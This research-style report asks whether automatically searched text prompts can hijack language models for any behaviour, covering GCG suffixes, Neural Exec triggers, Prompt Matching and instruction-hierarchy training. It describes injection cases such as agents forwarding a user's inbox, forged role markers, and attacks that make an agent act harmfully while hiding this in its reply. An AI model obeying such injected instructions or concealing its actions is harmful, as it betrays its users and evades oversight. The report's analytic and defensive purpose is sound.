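# Whether automatically found text prompts can serve as general-purpose hijacks of language models

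## The question and the background it needs

A hijack of a language model is an input that makes the model behave as an attacker chooses, against the wishes of its user or the company running it. People write some hijacks by hand, as ordinary sentences. Others come from a computer search that tries changes to a string of text and keeps those that bring the model closer to the behavior the attacker wants. The resulting string, called a trigger, often looks like gibberish.

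*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) is mostly about attacks that use pictures, but it also raises the question of this report. Bailey and colleagues slightly altered images and fed them to a vision-language model, meaning a language model that also accepts images. Different images made the model print a link to a malware site, copy the user's private input into an email command, comply with harmful requests, or answer questions as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Earlier studies that searched for text automatically had each targeted one kind of bad behaviour, such as misclassification or harmful output. Bailey and colleagues ran a text search for comparison, and it did well only on the harmful requests. They left open whether text attacks "can function as general-purpose hijacks". Every language model accepts text, but many don't accept images, so general-purpose text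 hijacks would affect many more models than image hijacks do.

### How a model turns tokens into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

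A rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. When sampling, the software divides the scores by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. Lower temperatures bring sampling closer to greedy decoding, and higher ones move it further away. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, and the model computes the next set of scores.

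A trigger that works every time under greedy decoding may work only some of the time under sampling, so the meaning of an attack result depends on the decoding rule. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) set the temperature to zero, which makes the model deterministic. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) drew 100 random outputs for each instruction in its main illustration and counted how often the model obeyed.

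The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place. In the notation of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, for an input of *n* tokens and an output of *H* tokens,

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1}).$$

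The search takes a target output and looks for input tokens that make the model assign that output a high probability. This is equivalent to minimizing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability.

A chat is also a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used model library, describes how software joins the messages of a conversation and adds control tokens to mark who is speaking. The format varies by model. A system prompt, in which the application's developer sets out the task and the rules, usually comes near the start. Jurafsky and Martin report that one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. The user's message follows. If the model can call tools, the contents of web pages, emails or files go into the same sequence. In many formats, a marker at the end opens the model's turn.

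An attacker usually writes one stretch in the middle of this input. The rest is the context, which the attacker may be unable to see or change. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some earlier attacks assumed control of the very last tokens before the model's output. In a chat, fixed tokens such as the closing marker always come between the attacker's text and the output, so the attack has to work despite the tokens that follow it.

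### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and looks for wording that gets past safety training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attack is in outside data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it follows the candidate's instruction instead of the recruiter's.

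Researchers use "prompt injection" in different senses. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper from OpenAI (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), also counts "direct" injections, in which the user attacks the developer's instructions. Bailey and colleagues use the term to cover jailbreaks too. The narrower sense, with an honest user and hostile outside text, is more useful for thinking about hijacks, because a trigger has to do different things in a jailbreak and an injection. A jailbreaker also writes the harmful request, so the trigger only has to make the model agree to it rather than refuse. In an injection, the trigger has to make the model drop the user's request and do something else, often one exact action.

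*Learning to Inject* (2026) observes that a model that is more likely to comply will not necessarily make the right tool call, so a search that rewards agreement only roughly approximates what an injection needs. Automated jailbreaks had advanced quickly by then, while injection still relied heavily on prompts that people wrote by hand. The gap has since narrowed somewhat. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that automated search can find working injections without manual effort.

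How much a hijack matters depends on what the model can do. In his talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), one of Zou's co-authors, showed ChatGPT writing a tutorial on hot-wiring a car in a live demonstration. He admitted that this was not a big deal, since the internet has plenty of worse material. He was concerned about larger systems that use a model to process text from strangers, which he compared to executing untrusted code.

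An agent is a system of that sort. It reads web pages and email, and it acts by writing commands that other software carries out, so anyone who controls what it writes also controls its actions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues give the example of an email assistant. The user asks to see the latest message, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to the message's sender, and the model forwards it. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A jailbroken chatbot mostly harms people through what its user does next, whereas an agent that follows injected instructions can directly harm a user who did nothing wrong.

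### Access to the model, and training against injection

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change at each point of the input would change the loss. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. The weights of commercial models are generally secret, so Zou and colleagues ran their search on open models and then tried the resulting text on closed ones, a step Kolter described as copying and pasting. Against agents, however, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that a black-box method clearly outperformed a gradient-based one.

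Developers can train a model to give some parts of its input more weight than others. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues compared the models of 2024 to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools. A model would follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it was consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot that sells cars would speak Spanish if a user asked it to, but would not follow an order to sell a car for one dollar.

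To teach this, they built two sorts of training data. For compatible instructions, they broke a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to write the same poem it had written for the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. For web browsing, they assumed that the model should ignore every instruction on a web page. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections that confused the first, then trained the first to give its original answer despite the injections.

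The method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against extraction of the system prompt by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests.

Such training is now common practice. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ranking system over user over tool as the usual scheme in current work, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers a dataset for strengthening that ranking in frontier models. Data not designed for this purpose may have a similar effect. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models in ordinary chat data nearly always follow system and user instructions, so a model learns to associate those roles with being followed from the statistics alone. Because the model relies on role labels, an attacker can exploit it by forging them. The same paper cites one such attack,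 ChatInject, which puts fake role markers inside tool output to make the output look more privileged than it is.

Commentators disagree about how far training can prevent prompt injection. David C argues that injection may never be fully preventable, because a model only predicts the next token and any line between data and instructions is imposed on a technology that has none. Recent scores look much better than that argument would suggest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's own system card, that no attack succeeded against the browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On a more general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic described its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark.

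These improvements are large, but they were measured against particular attacks. Zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and an attacker can try more than 129 times. Text found by automated search can also succeed where hand-written text fails. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, standard templates failed outright, while the suffixes in *Learning to Inject* succeeded at the attacker's task 21.88% of the time.

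### Why images came first

Each colour in a pixel can take 256 levels, and moving up or down by one level barely changes the image. The gradient predicts the effect of such small changes well, so an attacker can follow it step by step until the model produces the chosen output. Text can't be adjusted this gradually, because the attacker must either replace a token or leave it alone, and replacing one is such a large change that the gradient predicts its effect poorly.

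An attacker could try optimising the vectors of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, since these, unlike tokens, vary smoothly. Kolter explained that this rarely helps because the search finds a vector that works very well but doesn't correspond to any actual token. Image attacks avoid this problem because the model converts images into vectors of the same general kind, and those don't have to match any word.

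Qi and colleagues quantified the difference between the image and text searches. In the model MiniGPT-4, a small image takes up as much room as 32 tokens. There are roughly 10^362507 possible images of that size, compared with 10^128 texts of 32 words from a dictionary of ten thousand. The larger space helps the image search because the gradient guides it and there are many more places where a solution could be, although a larger space would normally be harder to search. When they ran both searches for the same number of steps on the same loss, the text search took about twelve times as much computation as the image search.

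### Text attacks from 2019 to 2023

Text attacks found by automated search are older than chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for triggers, short token sequences that would cause the same error on any input. They built on HotFlip, an earlier method that uses gradients to guess which token swaps will help. Adding three nonsense words to the front of film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also embedded a chosen false answer in a trigger, and a question-answering model gave exactly that answer to nearly half of the questions of some types. Other triggers made GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist text.

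These triggers were universal in that one trigger worked across many inputs, but each new target needed a new search. The team also reasoned that no trigger could force a text generator to produce one specific output whatever the user wrote, because a strong model continues the user's text grammatically. They settled for outputs with similar content. Bailey's images later forced one specific output across almost all the user inputs tested.

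By June 2023 the prospects for text prompts looked poor. Carlini and colleagues tested whether two existing search methods could use thirty tokens to make chat models produce short toxic phrases, counting any output that contained the phrase as a success. The better method succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 in its easier setting, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model with safety training.

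The failed searches could have meant that safety training worked or that the search methods were bad. To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions. They took fragments after which GPT-2 nearly always produces the same token ("Barack" leads to "Obama") and used brute force to find preceding text that made it produce a rare token instead. Then they had the search methods look for such text. The better method succeeded in 11.1% of cases, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Failing to find a text was evidently very weak evidence that none existed. They conjectured that a better search might induce harmful output from aligned models, partly because images could already do so. The evidence from images is suggestive at best, since a vector that an image can produce may not correspond to any words.

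That same summer, Zou and colleagues introduced a better search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests the candidates on the model itself. They looked for a single suffix that could be added to many different harmful requests and would make several models begin their answers with an agreement such as "Sure, here is". A model that began this way usually went on to answer the request. The suffixes also worked, to varying degrees, on commercial chatbots that the search had not used.

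This settled the conjecture about harmful output but did not answer Bailey's question, because the suffix only makes the model comply with whatever the user has just asked. The outputs vary only because the requests do. Making a model email its user's data to a stranger when the user asked for a summary requires a trigger that can override the request.

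## What would count as a general-purpose hijack

Bailey and colleagues never defined "general-purpose", but they did define a hijack, and their definition carries over to text with little change. It starts from the behaviour the attacker wants, which is a rule and not a single output. A behaviour *B* takes a context and returns the output the attacker wants in that context. An input *x* is a hijack for *B* if

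$$M(x, \text{ctx}) \approx B(\text{ctx}) \quad \text{for every } \text{ctx} \in C,$$

where *M* is the model and *C* is the set of contexts in which the attack has to work.

Their image attacks fit this form with different choices of *B*. For the malware link, *B* returns the same sentence whatever the user asks. For the email attack, *B* copies the context into a command, so the output changes with every user although the rule stays the same. For the jailbreak, *B* ideally returns what the model would have written before its safety training. An attacker may not have that earlier version, so the researchers used a stand-in that agrees to the request.

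In *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) sort the aims of prompt injection by how much the output depends on the user's request. A static objective is one fixed response, such as a fake security warning. A semi-dynamic objective is a fixed piece of text followed by a normal answer to the request. Under a dynamic objective, the attacker's message is part of the answer itself. For example, a user asks for a summary of an article, and the model replies that it can't provide one until the user emails private information to a certain address. Each objective is a single behaviour in Bailey's sense, even when no two outputs are alike, so the number of different outputs an attack produces is a poor measure of how many behaviours it can produce.

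### Behaviour Matching and Prompt Matching

To find a hijack for a given *B*, Bailey and colleagues minimise a loss summed over contexts, a procedure they call Behaviour Matching:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{\text{ctx} \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M^{\text{force}}(x, \text{ctx}, B(\text{ctx})),\, B(\text{ctx})\big).$$

For each context, the software computes the probability the model assigns to the target output, given the candidate *x* and that context. When the target is a text, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability already described. "Force" means that the model predicts each token from the target's preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have generated itself. Because the sum runs over all of *C*, a candidate that does well on one user request and badly on the rest gets a poor score. About 52,000 instructions served as *C*, and the string and email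 attacks were tested on 1,000 others.

The only part of this formula specific to images is the range of *x*. If *x* ranges over token sequences instead, optimising the same sum is a discrete optimisation problem. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) set up text attacks this way in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*. They split the context into the tokens before and after the attack, and minimise the average loss over random contexts.

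Behaviour Matching needs examples of the behaviour, and for some behaviours these are hard to write. Nobody wants to compose thousands of answers from a world in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. It is much easier to write an instruction *p* telling the model to believe this. Prompt Matching uses the model's own responses under that instruction as the target:

$$B_p(\text{ctx}) = M(I,\, p + \text{ctx}),$$

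where *I* is an ordinary image and *p* + ctx is the instruction followed by the user's text. The search then looks for an image that has the same effect when *p* is absent.

The target is the model's full set of output probabilities rather than its printed text, because the probabilities contain more information about *p*. For example, the model prints much the same answer with or without *p* when asked for the capital of the United States, so that answer contains almost no information about *p*. Bailey and colleagues also added 30,000 requests to repeat the previous sentence, which presumably helped because a model that has just read *p* would recite it.

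Prompt Matching, the method Bailey and colleagues used, looks for an image that makes the model give the same outputs as a written prompt would. An earlier group had tried to match the prompt's internal vectors instead, but couldn't get close enough to affect the model much. On 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower is, the best image succeeded 85% of the time and the written instruction 100%. Bailey and colleagues treat the instruction's score as a ceiling on what the image could achieve, which matters a good deal when the hijack is itself text.

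### The execution condition in Neural Exec

*Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) gives a different definition, which divides a prompt injection into a payload and an execution trigger. The payload is a plain-language instruction that the attacker wants carried out. The execution trigger is the text around it that makes the model treat the payload as an instruction instead of as data. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a French translation of a passage about the mandolin. In the passage, 20 trigger tokens surround a payload instructing the model to persuade the user to log in to a bank through a certain link. Mistral-7B, a small open model, gives the user four reasons to log in instead of translating the passage.

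Ideally, a trigger would do this for any payload in any surroundings:

$$\forall\, \alpha \in A,\ \Sigma \in K: \quad G(\Sigma(\Upsilon(\alpha))) \equiv G(\alpha).$$

Here α is a payload, Υ(α) is the payload with the trigger around it, and Σ is the host prompt, meaning the application's instructions and whatever else surrounds the attacker's text. *G* is the model's response under greedy decoding. The left side is the response to the whole prompt, and the right side is the response to the payload alone. The sign ≡ is looser than equality because there can be many acceptable ways to carry out an instruction. Pasquini and colleagues compare the effect to the *exec* call in an operating system, which replaces the running program with another one.

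Under Bailey's definition, an input only has to produce one fixed behaviour. The Neural Exec condition adds "for all payloads", so the same trigger has to work for a whole family of behaviours, and the attacker chooses among them by writing a sentence.

Read literally, though, the condition excludes some of the most important attacks, such as those with the payload "send the user's message to this address". Given that payload alone, the model has no user's message to send, so its response, the right-hand side of the condition, is useless as a target. To cover such attacks, a revised condition would borrow from Prompt Matching and compare the hijacked response with what the model would do if its own user had given the payload with the context still present.

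The condition also doesn't require the model to comply with payloads it would refuse from a user. If the payload asks for bomb instructions, then *G*(α) is a refusal, and a trigger that leads to the same refusal satisfies the equation. An ideal execution trigger only makes the model treat the attacker's sentence as a user's request, so an attacker who wanted harmful content would also need a jailbreak.

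### A general method, a general trigger, or one fixed text

"General-purpose" could describe the method of attack, meaning that an attacker can name any behaviour, run the same search, and get a text that produces it. Bailey's images were general in this sense, since each behaviour had its own image and search. Some text attacks repeat the search even more often. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections into long documents, includes a version of GCG that runs a new search for each injection in each document.

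The term could also describe a trigger, a single text that activates whatever payload is placed next to it. Pasquini and colleagues call such a trigger universal. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes a learned trigger that an attacker can put in front of any injected prompt. *LongPIBench* describes a narrower version, a separator that the attacker optimises once and can reuse with different injected prompts, but only within the same injected task. A general trigger would take much less effort to use than a general method, because once one person with white-box access had run the search, anyone could use the result with a payload they wrote themselves.

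The remaining possibility is a single fixed text *x* with no payload, which can produce only one behaviour. Under greedy decoding, the model gives exactly one output for *x* in each context, so *M*(*x*, ·) is a single rule. Therefore *x* can't be a hijack for two behaviours, *B*₁ and *B*₂, that call for different outputs in some context. Allowing approximate matches doesn't help much, because if the model's output is within a distance ε of both *B*₁ and *B*₂, the two behaviours are within 2ε of each other and so nearly the same. The same argument applies under sampling, where the model gives one probability distribution per context.

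The one behaviour can be complicated, however. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies injected instructions with a condition attached. At the first turn, the agent reads the instruction but only completes the user's harmless request. At the next turn, the user says thanks, which meets the condition, and the agent makes the attacker's tool call. This is still a single rule with a branch in it. An attacker could also inject a text that makes the agent obey every later message from a certain address. The outputs would then be unlimited, but only because the attacker keeps sending new messages, each of which is a payload that arrives late. To choose among behaviours, the attacker still has to write something different for each one, either in the trigger or next to it. So the open question is whether a method or a trigger can be general-purpose, since a text that does everything by itself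 can't be.

### Six tests

The most obvious test is whether the hijack can produce behaviours that differ in kind, such as outputting a fixed string, copying private text, answering many questions as if a false claim were true, or calling a tool. Forty different malware links would all be examples of one easy kind. A method passes if a new search succeeds for each behaviour, while a trigger passes only if the same tokens produce all of them.

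A hijack should also work in contexts that the search never used. This is harder for injections than for jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues point out that a jailbreaker usually knows the rest of the input, but someone who plants text in a document doesn't know what its readers will ask the model to do with it.

How closely the output must match the target depends on the behaviour. Bailey and colleagues counted the malware attack as a success only if the output matched the target string exactly, since a garbled link is useless. For the email attack they required a valid command with the user's text somewhere in the body, and for jailbreaks a reasonable effort to answer. Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per attack and averaged the share of the target string that appeared in them. An attack success rate of 80% on that measure could mean that the whole string appears in 80% of outputs, or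 that 80% of the string appears in every output, in which case a link might never work.

The next test is whether the behaviour persists until the response ends. For static objectives, Liu and colleagues put a stop token at the end of the target, so the search also penalises anything the model adds. For the other two kinds, they fix only the opening words and rely on the model to continue in the same way.

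Bailey asked about automatic attacks, so another test is whether a search found the prompt. A prompt can meet this test partly. Pasquini and colleagues started some searches from random tokens and others from triggers that people had already written, and any success from the second group is partly due to the person who wrote the trigger.

Finally, the attack should succeed where the model would not obey a plain instruction to do the same thing. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports success rates for five models before and after a search that used only the models' replies. The injected text worked 23% to 42% of the time before the search and 55% to 88% of the time after it. For GPT-4o the rate rose from 23.2% to 75.0%, so in at least half of the cases the search succeeded where the original text had failed. Without the starting rate, a reader might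 credit the search with all 75%.

### Hard cases

Bailey's formula leaves out whose wishes the model is meant to follow. If a user tells a chatbot to answer everything in French, the instruction reliably changes the output in every later context until the conversation ends. This satisfies the formula, yet nobody would call it a hijack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people construct injections, hold that an attack isn't an injection if there are no application or user instructions to override, however the attacker phrases it. Since developers rank a user's message above a web page, the same sentence can be an ordinary instruction when the user types it and a hijack when it comes from a web page. A user's message can also be a hijack if it makes a company's support bot recommend a competitor.

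Prompt Matching becomes odd when the hijack is text. The search is for a text that makes the model respond as it would to the prompt *p*, and *p* itself is a perfect answer. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, ran a search of this kind. They drew 100 outputs from a model under an ordinary prompt *p*\*, then looked for another prompt *p* that made those outputs as likely as possible. This approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

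$$d_{KL}(p^* \| p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big],$$

which measures how far apart the two prompts' output distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The original prompt scores zero by definition. For a request to describe how stars form, GPT-4's attempt to reconstruct the prompt from the outputs scored 16.3, and a garbled text found by search scored 4.4. Gibberish can evidently imitate a sentence more closely than a sensible paraphrase does. The imitation doesn't seem to go all the way through the model, either. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compared such pairs layer by layer in chat-trained models and found that they start out similar, drift apart in the middle layers and come back together sharply at the end.

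These garbled prompts fail the plain-instruction test for hijacks, however, because the original sentence does the same job better. Imitating a prompt is useful to an attacker only if something stops the attacker from using the prompt itself. Geiping and colleagues tried one such case by barring the search from using the tokens for the name "Sam Altman" and looking for other tokens that a model would treat as that name. The search succeeded, and the model told a joke about Altman, but they found such attacks moderately hard to produce and of little practical use. A more important obstacle is where the attacker can write. Suppose the attacker can write only inside a web page, and the target is the model's response when its user gives the instruction. Copying the instruction onto the page may do nothing, in which case the attacker needs a different prompt. This is also the amended version of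 the Neural Exec condition, and it seems the most useful way to apply Prompt Matching to text.

By Bailey's definition, a suffix that gets many harmful requests answered produces one behaviour, which is answering the request as if there had been no safety training. Papers such as *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) call such suffixes universal in the sense that they work on many requests. There is some case for calling the suffix a general trigger, because the jailbreaker also writes the request, which acts as a payload. But the suffix is needed only for requests the model would otherwise refuse, since a jailbreaker who wants it to print a link or copy out some text can usually just ask. The suffix is therefore a general trigger for jailbreaking, which is narrower than hijacking.

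Some texts work in only one context. Geiping and colleagues gave a chatbot the role of assistant at a car dealership, with orders never to grant a refund, and found 64 tokens that made it offer one every time. This is a hijack whose set *C* has a single member. How serious that limitation is depends on the attacker. A customer who knows the dealership's system prompt needs the text to work only there. Someone who plants text on a public web page needs it to work across thousands of different requests, because they can't run a new search for each visitor.

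Some attacks wear off during the response. Geiping and colleagues saw models open with the profanity that the attack had forced on them and then object to it, sometimes as though the user had written it. This is a failure if the attacker wanted a coherent lie, but if the attacker wanted a tool call, the software may have carried it out before the model objected. Scoring rules can also undercount successes. In Bailey's text baseline for the malware link, most outputs contained the target string followed by some wrong tokens, and the exact-match rule counted these as failures even though a user would have seen the link.

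*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that shows how much this can matter. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave a final reply that gave no hint of it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the action, and roughly half of those also met the requirement for the reply. With Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the attempts that produced the action also met that requirement.

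### Whether plain instructions already settle the question

People had arguably answered Bailey's question before anyone ran a search, because a sentence can describe almost any behaviour. Prompt Matching relies on this when it uses a written instruction to define success. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data, argues that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out injected ones exactly as written. On this view, text is inherently general-purpose, and gibberish is an indirect way to get the same result as a clear instruction.

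The competition gives this view some support. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37 scenarios counted. Dziemian and colleagues also found 63 successful attacks that were nearly identical. All of them told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and they differed by only a sentence or a few words. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This human-written template is very close to an execution trigger with interchangeable payloads.

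Most attempts in the same competition failed. Success rates ranged from 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, where attacks succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues chose the 63 similar attacks from the successful attempts, so these show how widely the template worked but not how often it failed.

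The argument in *Silent Egress* depends on what "following instructions" means. A model that perfectly followed the ranking proposed by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues would still be following instructions when it ignored an order on a web page. *Silent Egress* also suggests that more capable models may be more vulnerable. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation between capability and resistance, but it was not statistically significant. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models resisted better, and The Decoder's reported figures for Claude Opus 5 continue that trend.

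Whether plain instructions are enough to hijack a model depends on the model. If it obeys whatever it reads, they are enough, and an automatic search would mostly save the attacker some writing. But careful developers now try to build models that usually ignore injected instructions, and plain instructions do little against those.

Even if instructions settle the general point, it still matters whether a search can replace a skilled human attacker, whether it can force an exact string that the model would only paraphrase when told to write it, and whether its results can be reused. It also matters whether a search can produce behaviours that no instruction has yet produced in a given model. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens. People have tried a vanishingly small share of them, nearly all in ordinary language.

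## Whether a suitable text exists for every behaviour

There are far more possible behaviours than short texts, so some behaviours have no short text that produces them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^32 texts of 32 tokens. If a behaviour prescribes a 10-token output for each of 1,000 contexts, and each output can be chosen independently, there are 32,000^10,000 possible behaviours. Under greedy decoding, each text produces only one behaviour in a given model, so the 32-token texts can produce at most 32,000^32 of them. Nearly all of these behaviours are therefore out of reach, whatever the model or search method.

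The same counting argument applies when the model samples its output, if success means producing the right output with probability above one half, because at most one output can be that likely in any context. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved a version for a single request. If the prompt can be at most a fixed fraction of the answer's length, say 90%, then for every model there are long answers that no permitted prompt makes likely enough, because there are fewer permitted prompts than possible answers.

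### Behaviours with short descriptions

Most of the behaviours this excludes are of no use to an attacker, since a typical one is a table of a thousand unrelated random strings. The behaviours Bailey and colleagues chose can each be described in a sentence: print this link, copy the user's words into an email, answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Copying the user's words produces a different output in every context, but the attack doesn't have to supply the information that makes the outputs differ, because it is already in the context. Any claim that text can be general-purpose has to be limited to behaviours with short descriptions, like these.

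Even if a behaviour has a short description in English, a suitable attack text may not exist. The text has to produce the behaviour in the model under attack, from the place where the attacker can write. If a model ignored every order on a web page, there might be no short web text that made it print the link, even if its user could easily get it to do so. The count shows which behaviours no short text can produce, but it can't show that any particular behaviour is possible.

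An attacker with room for a longer prompt could write out the whole table of requests and answers. Yu and colleagues showed that this can work in principle. For almost any set of requests, they could design a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that can be prompted to give any chosen answers up to a set length. The prompt's length grows roughly in proportion to the number of requests, which is about the minimum that the counting argument requires. But they designed the transformer around those particular requests. They also proved that if the answers can be of any length, there are sets of requests for which no transformer can be prompted to give every possible choice of answers, even with prompts much longer than the answers.

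As the prompt gets longer, the request's influence on the output shrinks roughly in proportion to its share of the whole input, until the model gives the same answer to any two requests with the same length and the same last token. This would suit an attacker who wants every user to see the same link, but not one who needs the model to copy each user's own words. The proof doesn't give the prompt length at which this effect would begin in a real model.

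When a prompt is much shorter than the answer, its effect fades as the answer grows, and the average loss per token ends up close to what it would have been with no prompt. A short prompt can still trigger a very long output if each part of the output makes the next part likely, as when the model repeats a word.

### Behaviours that already have some probability

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any non-zero probability of showing a bad behaviour, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. By "behaviour" they mean a trait, such as politeness or agreeableness, that a scoring function rates from −1 to +1 for each sentence. This definition is looser than a rule that assigns an output to every context.

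They write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

It is as if one of two authors, one nasty and one pleasant, had written each text, and the nasty one got the job with probability α. Safety training can make α tiny. A prompt changes the odds, however, because it is evidence about which author is at work. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt *s* the odds in favour of the nasty author are

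$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If an attacker writes sentences that are typical of the nasty author but not of the pleasant one, the model therefore continues as the nasty author would.

The theorem needs the components to satisfy two conditions. They must stay distinguishable, which means that after any number of sentences drawn from $P_-$, their predictions for the next sentence still differ by more than β on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each further sentence then multiplies the odds by about $e^\beta$. And the average score of $P_-$ must be at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Then, for any ε above zero, some prompt pushes the whole model's average score for its next sentence below γ + ε, and its length is

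$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

Prompt length is measured in sentences. The required length depends on the logarithm of α, so making a behaviour rarer gives little protection. Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 for the traits they studied in Llama models, and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 30, the nasty author has a probability of about one in ten trillion, but with β at 10 and ε at 0.01, four sentences are still enough.

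### How strong the assumptions are

Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two parts, so the split itself assumes nothing. The strong assumption is that one part stays bad after every prompt. Suppose that, whatever came before, the model's next sentence never had more than a 90% chance of being bad. A run of 100 bad sentences would then have a probability of at most 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, and the probability would fall towards zero as runs got longer. But a component that always writes bad sentences and has a fixed weight α gives bad runs of every length a probability of at least α. So a model with such a component must already have some opening after which the next sentence is almost certain to be bad. The assumption almost contains the conclusion, and the theorem's main contribution is the bound on length.

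Some models may well lack such a component. Geiping and colleagues saw chat models generate objections to profanity that an attack had just made them produce, which a persistently nasty writer would not do.

"Non-zero probability" also makes the theorem sound broader than it is. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every string has some chance of appearing, including any malware link. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a prompt that produces a given string, because a single string isn't a component that keeps misbehaving sentence after sentence. The theorem covers traits and personas, so it is more relevant to jailbreaks than to injections that need one exact tool call.

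The evidence for distinguishability is indirect. Nobody knows how to extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on disagreeable statements and used it as the nasty component. With the ordinary chat model as the pleasant component, the divergence stayed above about 20. They then sampled prompts from the disagreeable copy and gave them to the chat model, which moved towards the copy's behaviour after about three sentences, as the theory predicted. The ordinary chat model represented the pleasant component in the first experiment and the whole mixture in the second. The results show that a few sentences in character can change a 2023 chat model's manner, but they are weaker evidence that the model is the kind of mixture the theorem requires.

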